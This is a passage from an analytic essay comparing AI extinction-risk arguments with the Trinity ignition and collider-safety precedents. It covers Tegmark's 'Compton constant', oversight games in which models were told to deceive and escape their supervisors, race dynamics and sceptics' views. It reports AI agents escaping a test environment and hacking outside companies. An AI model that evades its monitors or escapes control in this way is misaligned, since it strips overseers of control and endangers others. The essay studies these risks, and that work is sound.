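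This complaint applies to Häggström's paper. He asks what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable for GPT-5 and answers that current risk levels are in double-digit percentages, but he never estimates how much of that risk GPT-5 would add. He warns against applying a limit to each model separately because risks accumulate from one release to the next.

For a single company, the figure to compare with Compton's is the chance of catastrophe if it keeps developing frontier AI minus the chance if it stops. If rivals would build much the same thing a few months later, that difference could be far smaller than 10%.

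One company's contribution to the risk would have to be very small to meet Compton's limit of three in a million. If its withdrawal reduced the world's risk from 10% to 9.9%, its contribution would be a tenth of a percentage point, which is more than 300 times that limit. A leading company whose competitors hurry to match its advances probably contributes more. The risk from a model already on sale would also have to be very small to meet the limit, and calling that risk "low" does not give a figure to compare with it.

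The objection also doesn't defend the industry as a whole, because every developer could truthfully say that most of the risk comes from the others, and the total would still be 10%. It does mean that the argument is a stronger case for governments and companies to stop together than for one laboratory to stop alone, and Coxon asked for a coordinated slowdown.

### Stating high odds while working to lower them

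A doctor who estimates that a patient has a 10% chance of dying is not admitting fault, because the illness causes the danger and the doctor is trying to help. Some AI developers see their position similarly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. He describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that humanity cannot avoid, and wants a plan to defeat the risks. If someone will build the technology anyway, a careful company at the frontier might reduce the danger. A stated 10% could then be the risk that remains after the company's efforts have lowered it from, say, 12%.

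So a high P(doom) is not enough by itself to condemn or clear the person who states it. Their company could have lowered the risk to 10% from 12% or raised it from 9%, and that added percentage point would be more than 3,000 times Compton's limit. Developers who defend themselves this way need to estimate the risk both with and without their company. Hubinger gave only the overall figure.

Anthropic's work may not reduce the risk overall. The comparison with a doctor fits safety research well, but Anthropic also trains more capable models, which is what Coxon objected to. Hubinger himself says that the effort to solve alignment is not clearly on track. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set for itself on developing dangerous models. The article also describes the situation as a trap in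 which everyone believes in the risk and nobody thinks that stopping alone would help.

The Manhattan Project's scientists also had a rival, or believed they did, but by Buck's account Compton would still have stopped. *Forestalling atmospheric ignition* raises the same difficulty for the end of the war, since the Soviet Union would presumably have tested a bomb eventually without an international agreement. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, used the ignition story in a comment on a petition about pacing AI development to express the fear that competition with China will push developers into taking excessive risks, as the bomb project supposedly did.

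If physicists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, no country racing to build the bomb could have gained by testing first, and a German or Soviet physicist could have checked the calculation and reached the same conclusion. A laboratory that stops work on AI has no such calculation to show its competitors, who may think that it is wrong about the danger and that they stand to gain a great deal by carrying on.

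Many developers already accept part of the conclusion. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September, Amodei said, "We need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). But they have not accepted that they should stop building while they wait for everyone else to agree.

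The physics cases give the critics only limited support on this point. The Manhattan Project's scientists kept designing the bomb while a few of them did the calculations. Compton reportedly would have given up the project, but its danger lay in one identifiable act, the explosion. Brookhaven's physicists likewise wrote their review while the collider was nearing completion. Both cases support a check before the dangerous step, with work continuing until then. That step is harder to identify in AI development. The most likely candidate is the point at which AI systems begin to improve themselves with little human help, which alarmed both Coxon and Hubinger. But developers may approach that point gradually over many models, with no single test to call off.

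## The proposal that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant"

A milder reading of the Trinity story is that scientists may build something dangerous if they first work out how dangerous it is. In May 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, called on AI companies to do this before releasing a superintelligent AI. He wanted them to calculate the probability that humans will lose control of it, and he named this probability the Compton constant. "They have to calculate the percentage," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The article reports that Tegmark had done a calculation like Compton's and got 90%.

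He also hoped that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, because a laboratory that stops work today has no calculation to show its competitors. If the leading companies all reached a similar, alarming number by a published method, each would know that the others saw the danger too, and governments would have something firmer to act on than executives' guesses.

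### One number for each occasion

Tegmark wrote the paper behind the proposal with three of his students. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examine a plan for controlling superintelligence in which a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and so on. In test games, weaker models often failed to supervise stronger ones. The paper ends by giving the name Compton constant to p, the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control on one occasion when people try to control it this way. (It calls the story about Compton apocryphal and gives his number as ten times what Buck reported.)

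The Compton constant is narrower than most people's P(doom) because it concerns one event on one occasion. It doesn't account for the possibility that an AI that escaped control might not kill everyone, or that people could cause a catastrophe with an AI that obeyed them perfectly.

Humanity would probably have to keep control more than once. Suppose that the occasions come at regular intervals of length τ, that p is the same each time, and that a single failure is permanent. The chance of still being in control after a time t is then

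P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

and the half-life of control, the time at which this chance has fallen to one half, is

t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p).

The paper prints the first formula with a stray minus sign and the second without the lower logarithm, but the intention is clear.

| p on each occasion | Half-life, in intervals | Chance of still being in control after ten occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Three in a million (Compton's reported limit) | About 231,000 | 99.997% |
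| 10% | About 6.6 | 35% |
| 90% (Tegmark's figure) | About 0.3 | One in ten billion |

If p were 10% and the occasions came once a year, humans would more likely than not have lost control by the seventh year. If p were 90%, the half-life would be 0.3 intervals, meaning that humans would probably lose control on the first occasion. Engels and colleagues point out that policy could also make the occasions rarer. At one a decade, the half-life for a p of 10% would rise from 6.6 years to 66. For a p of 90%, rarer occasions would only delay a probable loss of control.

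The formula partly addresses the possibility that AI development has no single decisive test. The RHIC physicists took a similar step when they multiplied a bound on the danger of one collision by the number of collisions the machine would make. But the formula treats the occasions as independent, which may be wrong for AI. For example, a company might set p at 10% because it sees a one-in-ten chance that its method of control is fundamentally flawed. If a flawed method fails the first time and a sound one keeps working, the chance of still being in control after ten occasions is 90%, rather than the 35% the formula gives.

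On the other hand, later systems would presumably be more capable and harder to control, so p could rise from one occasion to the next. A company that published a single constant would need to explain which of these situations it assumed.

### Where the 90% comes from

The press repeated Tegmark's figure as a finding. PC Gamer, for instance, wrote that he had "found it to be 90% likely" that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity. Engels and colleagues are less definite. They estimate that when the strongest AI is 400 points above the first supervisor on a chess-style rating scale, oversight would succeed about 10% of the time in the least favourable of their four games and about 51% in the most favourable. The estimated failure rate therefore ranges from about 49% to 90%, with Tegmark's figure at the top.

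In late 2025 Tegmark debated AI regulation with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, *Superintelligence*, Tegmark says that control failed 92% of the time in "our most optimistic scenario". The paper's estimate for its most optimistic game is much lower, at about half the time. Control fails more often as the gap in ability widens, so he may have been thinking of a much stronger AI. In that case, the 92% figure depends heavily on how much stronger he assumed it to be.

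Even the worst result in the games implies a 90% chance of losing control of a real superintelligence only under further assumptions. The researchers told their models to deceive the supervisor, so the failure rates apply only to an AI that tries to escape. If there were an even chance that a superintelligence would try, and it never escaped by accident, the 90% would become 45%. Tegmark's figure also assumes that companies rely on this method with no effective backup, and that an AI which beats its supervisors stays out of control for good.

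His "over 90%" estimate also assumes that governments do nothing. He told Ball that it applies if AI continues without anything like the US drug regulator. But he was "quite optimistic", because he expected the American and Chinese governments to stop anyone from building a system they could not control.

The paper is more cautious than Tegmark's public statements. It leaves open whether this kind of oversight will work in the real world, and says that its method could estimate p once researchers apply it in more realistic settings. It also explains why its results could be wrong in either direction. A model that describes an escape in a game might be unable to carry it out, but a model trained to deceive might do better than one merely told to. In a real chain of supervisors, a mistake at one step could make mistakes at the next more or less likely. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*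 was on the programme of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025, but that doesn't add support for a 90% figure that goes beyond the paper.

### Games and nitrogen

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overstated the danger in their energy balance, so if they had understood the process correctly, the real atmosphere had to be safer than their calculation suggested.

Success rates in games offer no such guarantee. They measure how certain models performed at certain tasks, and changing the task moved the estimate from 10% to 51%. Nobody can show that a superintelligence would be at least as easy to supervise as a language model playing a game in 2025, so a very low constant calculated from such games would give little reassurance. A high constant would be more informative. If models cannot reliably supervise somewhat stronger ones in a simple game, that is a reason not to rely entirely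 on the same plan with a superintelligence, although real supervisors might have advantages that the games leave out.

The name "Compton constant" is also misleading, because the physicists' ignition study gave no probability. A company that followed their example closely would publish an argument that its AI could not escape even if it were as hostile and capable as possible. This would be much harder than producing a percentage, and would require a theory of such systems comparable to the nuclear physics that Konopinski and his colleagues already had.

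Some mathematicians have started to look for a better theoretical foundation for discussing extinction risk from AI. This is one aim of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman announced in September 2026, shortly after winning a Fields Medal and giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers, who sits on its advisory panel, describes the institute in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He estimates that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives on average. But according to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

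Any calculation also needs a precise description of the disaster. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. He complains that people who warn of extinction name the hazard only as "AI", which is far too vague. "Loss of control" is more precise but still covers very different events. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities in AI safety, uses the term both for AI systems that actively undermine human control and for people passively handing control over. People could hand over control without any AI trying to escape, so a game between a prisoner and a guard cannot measure the probability of that happening.

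### Whether anyone would believe the figure

A company that calculates its own Compton constant chooses the tests and assumptions, and it could lose its most valuable product if the result is high. It would therefore be tempted to pick whichever test gave the lowest number.

The physics reviews were not very independent either, since the laboratories commissioned them. Their conclusions were believable mainly because outsiders such as Kent could check them without access to the collider. An AI company's calculation would depend on tests of unreleased models, so outsiders could check it only if the company gave them access. Agreement between several companies would help less than Tegmark hopes if they all used the same method, because any error in the method would affect all their results.

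In the debate with Ball, Tegmark answered that experts with no financial stake should judge the calculation. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years before it can start building. Engels and colleagues cite the same American limit, as well as a limit of 10⁻⁵ fatalities per flight hour for civil aircraft. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Tegmark also says he would be happy to start with a single light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its AI would not overthrow the American government.

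Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators ask for many specific facts about an aircraft's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbines, rather than proof that it will never crash, and that it takes experience to learn which facts matter. He didn't think anyone yet knew the equivalent facts for a general-purpose AI. He also argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, whereas physicists could rule out ignition by calculation.

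Ball is largely right about the current state of the science. Song and colleagues write that measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. Engels and colleagues partly address Ball's second point by measuring how control gets harder across existing models and extending the trend to stronger ones. But this works only if the trend holds for systems unlike any that exist.

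Tegmark's proposal does not depend on companies being able to do the calculation, however, because requiring it would in practice ban superintelligence until an adequate calculation exists. He expected that nobody could yet make the case for a superintelligence, and thought it would be fine to wait 20 years while companies built AI tools that people can control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit he co-founded, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

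Ball was strongly opposed to the proposal because he wants safety standards to develop gradually from experience. He worried that waiting would have serious downsides, and that interest groups would use a licensing system to block useful AI that threatened jobs. But he said that if Tegmark could turn his worry into a concrete test with credible backing, the companies would probably run it voluntarily.

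How much delay is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the disaster is, and the two men disagreed widely about that. When the host asked for his P(doom), Ball said 0.01% "or something like that". He later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. The figure was for an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people, which is a narrower event than losing control. Even so, this sceptic's figure is about 33 times Compton's reported limit.

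### What researchers and companies have done

*The Singapore Consensus*, which grew out of a conference held two weeks before Tegmark's call, contains part of the same idea. It recommends taking the most promising strategies for controlling AI and "attempting to quantify their success probability", and cites the work of Engels and colleagues as an example. Tegmark helped to plan and write the document, so it is not quite an outside endorsement. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference, and the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The contributors took part as individuals, and the document does not commit their employers to publishing anything.

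Song and colleagues note that existing regulations and company commitments already require developers to assess risks rigorously. But the thresholds that trigger action often depend on what a model can do in tests, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack. A company can use these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards without estimating the chance of losing control.

The best-known estimate from inside an AI company since Tegmark's call is Hubinger's, of more than 10%. Franzen (2026) writes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Hubinger "personally estimated" it, and Anthropic did not present it as a calculation. Days later, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier development and involve more outside observers. If a company did calculate a Compton constant, such observers could make the calculation much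 easier to check.

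## The case that the precedents permit going ahead

A company that managed to calculate its Compton constant would still have to decide whether the result was low enough. The physicists went ahead although they could not rule out every possible error, so an AI developer might argue that it may do the same. It could add that the potential benefits of AI are far greater than those of a bomb or a collider, and that if careful companies stop, less careful ones will build the same thing.

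The writers who have worked out these arguments in most detail do not start from the physics cases. Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, defines his Faust parameter without mentioning ignition or colliders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the analogy of a patient facing surgery, and the economist Charles Jones uses a model of growth. They share with Compton the idea that a good enough reason can justify some risk of catastrophe. Häggström and Alex Zhao do cite the ignition story, but both treat it as a warning.

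### Some risk is unavoidable

The ignition report did not rule out that the air could burn in a way it had not modelled, and the RHIC reviewers could not prove safety from observations alone. If any remaining doubt were a reason to stop, RHIC and much else should never have gone ahead.

Even Häggström accepts some very small risks. He would let his taxi driver try a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. He thinks crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, given that a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. If Buck reported him correctly, Compton would also have gone ahead at a risk of one or two in a million.

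All this puts the limit above zero, but gives no reason to put it anywhere near 1%. Engineers open bridges knowing that any bridge might collapse. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book calling for a global ban on advanced AI, points out that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He writes, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that if they disagreed like that about a bridge, "it'd be closed immediately".

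A defender of AI could point out that the physicists also accepted a risk of unknown size, since they never measured their remaining doubt. But their arguments all supported the view that going ahead was safe. AI developers have no comparable arguments, and some of the people closest to the work think the danger is above 10%.

### Aaronson's bargain

Aaronson wrote his post in February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, for people who had asked him whether systems like GPT should exist. He defined the Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

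In this original form, the bargain offers knowledge, so it resembles a collider more than a bomb. But a collider answers only a few questions, so on Aaronson's terms it would presumably justify only a small part of the 2% risk. The same goes for a single new AI model, since 35 releases at 2% each would more likely than not end humanity.

People soon took the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. About two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had never said this. His actual estimate happened to be the same, at around a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, climate change or something else, at much more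 than 2%. He therefore favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution".

Aaronson's estimate of his Faust parameter is rough. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes that he got it by taking the geometric mean of the 50% his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1% his other friends might. The ordinary average of those two numbers is 25%, more than ten times his estimate.

The hope that AI will remove other dangers is a serious argument for building it, but it justifies accepting only a limited risk from AI. Suppose other dangers have a 10% chance of ending humanity this century, and AI would remove them all. Building it improves humanity's chances of survival only if the risk from AI is below 10%. If the other dangers are spread evenly over the century, a ten-year delay exposes people to only about one percentage point of that risk. So if ten more years of safety research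 would cut the risk from AI by more than a percentage point, waiting is the better choice.

Aaronson also warns that caution can do great harm. Campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but in his view they forced it to burn more fossil fuels and helped cause the climate crisis. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks stopping is always safe. However, unlike a mistake that kills everyone, too much caution about reactors can be corrected, because a country can still build them later.

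### Growth against extinction

Jones asked in 2024 how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. At 1% a year, the cumulative risk would reach about 10% after ten years and a third after forty. He imagined a planner who chooses when to switch the AI off to maximize total welfare.

As Bostrom summarises the results, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If doubling someone's income always improved their life by the same amount, decades of rapid growth might be worth a considerable risk, but if extra income soon stopped mattering, a rich society would gain little by risking extinction. Jones also found that the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk if AI lowers death rates. Lower death rates add years of life, which are also what extinction would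 take away, so they are a different kind of benefit from higher incomes.

The planner's off switch is the weakest part of the comparison with real AI. A company racing its competitors cannot easily stop when the calculations show that it should, and a superintelligence that had escaped human control might not let anyone stop it. Economists' models also lead to different conclusions. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, took *The Economics of p(doom)* by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner as a case for shutting AI down.

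### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom bases his whole argument on the prospect of longer lives. He compares developing superintelligence to the situation of a patient with severe heart disease, who must choose between an operation that may kill at once and an illness that will kill before long. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics often use. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

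He first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, then launching increases the average person's remaining life expectancy when

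(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The argument does not depend on the 1,400 years, which may sound far-fetched. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, and his formula gives a limit for any smaller gain.

| Average gain in life expectancy if the launch succeeds | Highest acceptable chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| 1,360 years | 97% |
| 20 years | 33% |
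| 4.4 years | 10% |
| 10 months | 2% (Aaronson's Faust parameter) |
| About an hour | Three in a million (Compton's reported limit) |

By this reckoning, a risk at Compton's limit would be acceptable if taking it gave everyone an extra hour of life. Few people would agree, because the formula counts extinction only as the loss of the years that people now alive would otherwise have had.

Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait while researchers make AI safer, since the choice is not really between launching now and never launching. In each year of waiting, about 2.5% of the people now alive die before they can benefit. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and research cuts it by a fifth each year, the best time to launch in his simplest timing model is after about three years, when the risk is still about 10%. Getting the risk down to three in a million would take about 50 years, and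 by then about seven in ten of the people now alive would have died.

The best answer to anyone who thinks AI developers should meet the physicists' standard is that delaying superintelligence could do far more harm than delaying a collider. If Bostrom is right about the medical advances superintelligence would bring, hundreds of millions of people would die because of a ten-year delay, whereas physicists would have lost only some measurements if RHIC had been postponed for as long.

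The best waiting time before launch is longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with the life they have, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. It is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and research makes slow progress. If the risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch. But Häggström points out with horror in *Full speed ahead!* that some combinations of assumptions favour launching at once even at a 95% risk.

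In the more elaborate versions of the model, it is often best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. The physicists did something similar when they kept building while they checked. But the plan assumes that a system does little harm before its launch. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

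Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, introduces Bostrom's argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with the line "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom is more guarded, writing that his discussion does not by itself imply any particular policy. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that he has left out other important factors.

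The most important omission is everyone not yet born, since Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive. Häggström finds this startling in a philosopher who made his name by arguing for the importance of future generations, and Bostrom himself notes that his 2003 work allowed for very long delays if they made extinction less likely. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Counting their years equally with ours lowers the highest acceptable risk of launching now from 97% to less than one in a million, which is stricter than Compton's limit. This assumes that waiting long enough would make superintelligence safe, and that these future people would then live as long as if a launch today had succeeded.

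Häggström also doubts that even the living would accept the bargain. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. A reader replied that he would accept 1% and seriously consider 20%. Häggström answered that this clashed with his experience of ordinary people, but admitted that his evidence was anecdotal and said that somebody should at least ask them. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that people want things his calculations leave out, such as happy lives for their children or the world's survival, but defended the calculations as one part of a more complex ethical view.

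The comparison with surgery also leaves out a conflict between patients. Old and sick people have fewer years to lose, so on Bostrom's reasoning they should want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people should. A hospital can operate on one patient today and another in ten years, but superintelligence would arrive for everyone at once.

### The rival who would build it anyway

Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. A developer who shares this fear has to weigh the risk of building AI against the risk of letting someone else build it first. On this view, a careful company might reduce the danger by building it before its competitors do.

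Joining the race to stop a careless rival from winning makes sense only if the rival would carry on anyway, the careful company is safer, and the race does not make both of them more reckless. Suppose a careless company working alone would run a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a careful one 10%. If competition adds five percentage points to each and they are equally likely to win, the overall risk is still 20%, so the careful company has not reduced it by joining. Some people in the industry think competition does make companies more reckless. Jeremy Hadfield, who works at Anthropic, says the relentless pace pushes AI companies to cut corners on safety.

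The Manhattan Project had as frightening a rival as anyone could imagine, but according to Buck, Compton would have accepted Nazi rule rather than risk ending mankind. Buck published this 14 years after the war, when he no longer faced that choice. Still, if she reported him correctly, fear of a German bomb could persuade him to accept a risk of up to three in a million, but not one of 1% or more.

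Someone who fears China might object that the Nazis would eventually have fallen, whereas a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever. A permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe, so preventing it could justify a substantial risk of extinction. This is a good objection in principle, but anyone who relies on it needs to estimate how likely permanent dictatorship is if they hold back, and how much their own project reduces that chance.

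The wartime case also shows how a project can continue after the race that started it has ended. The imaginary scientist in *Forestalling atmospheric ignition* knows that Germany is close to defeat and that Japan will lose with or without the bomb. Germany surrendered in May, and the test went ahead in July. A company that promises to slow down once it has a safe lead might likewise find reasons to carry on.

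"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement eventually signed by more than 1,200 AI company employees, brought the ignition story into the argument about races. It asked the American government to help develop tools for pacing AI. The signatories wanted an international effort because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Dean Ball, who had opposed Tegmark's proposal and has since joined OpenAI, signed it. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent.

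Zhao's comment appears in *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the signatures and comments. He thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China is the much larger threat. He writes that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere "but chose to run a test detonation anyways". This misdescribes what the physicists believed by then, but Zhao clearly offers it as a warning about races, not as an excuse. He fears that such a race could destroy key infrastructure or disempower humanity.

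Other signatories accept that a company cannot safely stop alone. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advance. But he says any serious attempt to buy time must be international and enforceable. On this view, a race is a reason to negotiate a joint slowdown, and a company should carry on only until one is agreed.

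### If ignition had been certain

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. They may all be safer if they all slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. The essay *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* imagines a case without this dilemma, in which the Manhattan Project's calculation had shown, in a way anyone could check, that the first uncontrolled chain reaction would certainly burn the atmosphere. Each power would then have had a selfish reason to stop.

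That world would still have been frightening, because one reckless group with enough uranium could have ended it. The essay suggests that governments might have secured the world's uranium, watched for enrichment plants, punished anyone who built one, and perhaps settled the Moon and Mars. The great powers would have had a strong shared reason to police everyone else. The essay raises this case in the hope that someone might prove that aligning a superintelligence is impossible, which could change the AI race in the same way.

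Nobody has such a proof, and a 10% danger would not deter governments as a certain one would, even if they all agreed on the figure. A leader who feared permanent defeat might well accept a 10% chance of killing everyone, particularly if the enemy seemed ready to do the same. Governments are also far from agreeing on the figure. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, another of the signatories, says that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

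Rivals would also need to check that the others had stopped. Enriching uranium takes large plants, which inspectors can look for. Training the most capable AI takes large data centres, which are also hard to hide. But Bostrom warns that a pause could drive work into secret programmes, or last until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware.

Shared experience might partly replace a calculation. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thinks coordination will become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies can see that the others also want to slow down. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July quickly affected Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of moving fast. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. However, an incident like this is much easier to explain away than a calculation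 that anyone can repeat. A rival government could study the same escape and decide that it needed better security rather than a slower programme.

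## The case that AI catastrophe is another false alarm

The nuclear explosions of 1945 did not ignite the atmosphere, and no particle collider has destroyed the Earth. A sceptic takes both cases to show that clever people can frighten themselves with a disaster that was never going to happen, and that AI developers who talk about a 10% chance of extinction are probably doing the same.

Few of the best-known sceptics cite the physics cases. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he complains that scientists and technologists keep finding new ways for the world to end, citing the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who warned in 2003 that a collider might create a black hole or a strangelet. Pinker doesn't explain why physicists rejected these scenarios. Rees is also an odd example of an alarmist, since his own work with Piet Hut helped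 to rule out a vacuum collapse. The physicist Tony Rothman had earlier complained in Project Syndicate that sensational journalism was making doomsday panics, including the LHC scare, more frequent and more damaging.

Atmospheric ignition comes up even less often. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* describes how Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the Trinity test would set fire to the atmosphere, but it uses the story to introduce existential risks, not to dismiss them. Most sceptics cite other kinds of failed prophecy instead.

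### A long list of failed prophecies

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, by the political scientist John Mueller (2026), starts with a British prime minister's prediction that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. Later alarmists worried about Japan, then China, then terrorism, and Mueller writes that as each threat subsided, they were left with AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay by James Lewis for the Washington think tank CSIS, adds a magazine's 1964 announcement that the age of famine had begun, and predictions from the 1970s that the Earth, which now has 8 billion people, could not support 4 billion. Neither Mueller nor Lewis mentions ignition or colliders.

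Some of the items on these lists were exaggerated warnings of real dangers, not false alarms. Lewis includes a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. A pandemic began within months, and by Lewis's own figure it killed 7 million people. The war in Mueller's first example also happened, and killed about 7% of Europe's population, according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026).

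Precautions may have prevented other predicted disasters. Palladium, which is also sceptical of technological doomsdays, describes how most wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s, and how manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Pinker answers this objection well for one of his own examples, the Y2K bug, which many people expected to crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion on repairs, but many countries and small businesses that had not prepared had no trouble either. No such comparison is possible for AI extinction, because it would also kill everyone in a country that had taken every precaution.

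Mueller also thinks that today's alarmists have made themselves hard to refute. Morgenthau lost credibility when the war he predicted did not come, but if humanity survives the next decade, anyone who put the chance of extinction at 10% can claim to have been "90 percent right". Survival would prove little. After a safe decade, someone who had thought a 10% risk and no risk equally likely would still give the 10% view a 47% chance of having been correct. The same reasoning limits what sceptics can infer from any single disaster that failed to happen.

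It is easier to tell when a more specific forecast has failed. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, challenges *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. One of its authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker points out that its authors called 2027 the most likely year, which was then only six weeks away. However, the killing in the passage he quotes takes place in mid-2030, so the scenario can't be called a false alarm before then.

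If everything on the sceptics' lists was a false alarm, a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can estimate the chance that the next alarm is real. For someone who knows nothing else, that chance is 1/(n + 2) after n false alarms. Ten false alarms give about 8% and a hundred give about 1%. It would take more than 300,000 to reach Compton's reported limit of three in a million. The rule starts from even odds, which is generous to the alarmists, and a sceptic may reasonably start much lower. But the reason for doing so has to come from something about AI, because the lists don't supply one. Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge apart from the trend.

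### A possibility that nobody can rule out

Sceptics also object to basing policy on a mere possibility. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that unknowns multiply so quickly in longer-range forecasts that planning around them becomes impractical, and that public debate should focus on real problems instead. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, counts fraud and deepfakes that undermine democracy among these problems.

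Pinker adds that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. The American government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by saying that it could not wait for proof of a nuclear programme, since the proof might be a mushroom cloud. Iraq is a fair warning against acting on fear alone, but the response there was a war, and the harms of slower AI development would be very different. Pinker also worries that people who hear too many predictions of doom will stop trying to prevent disasters.

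In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben asks when a small chance of extinction should count, starting with the LHC. In 2008 the German chemist Otto Rössler sued CERN, fearing that the collider might make a black hole and destroy the Earth. Leben writes that most physicists called this extremely unlikely, but none declared it utterly impossible. If extinction is an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh any finite benefit, which would mean the collider should have stayed off.

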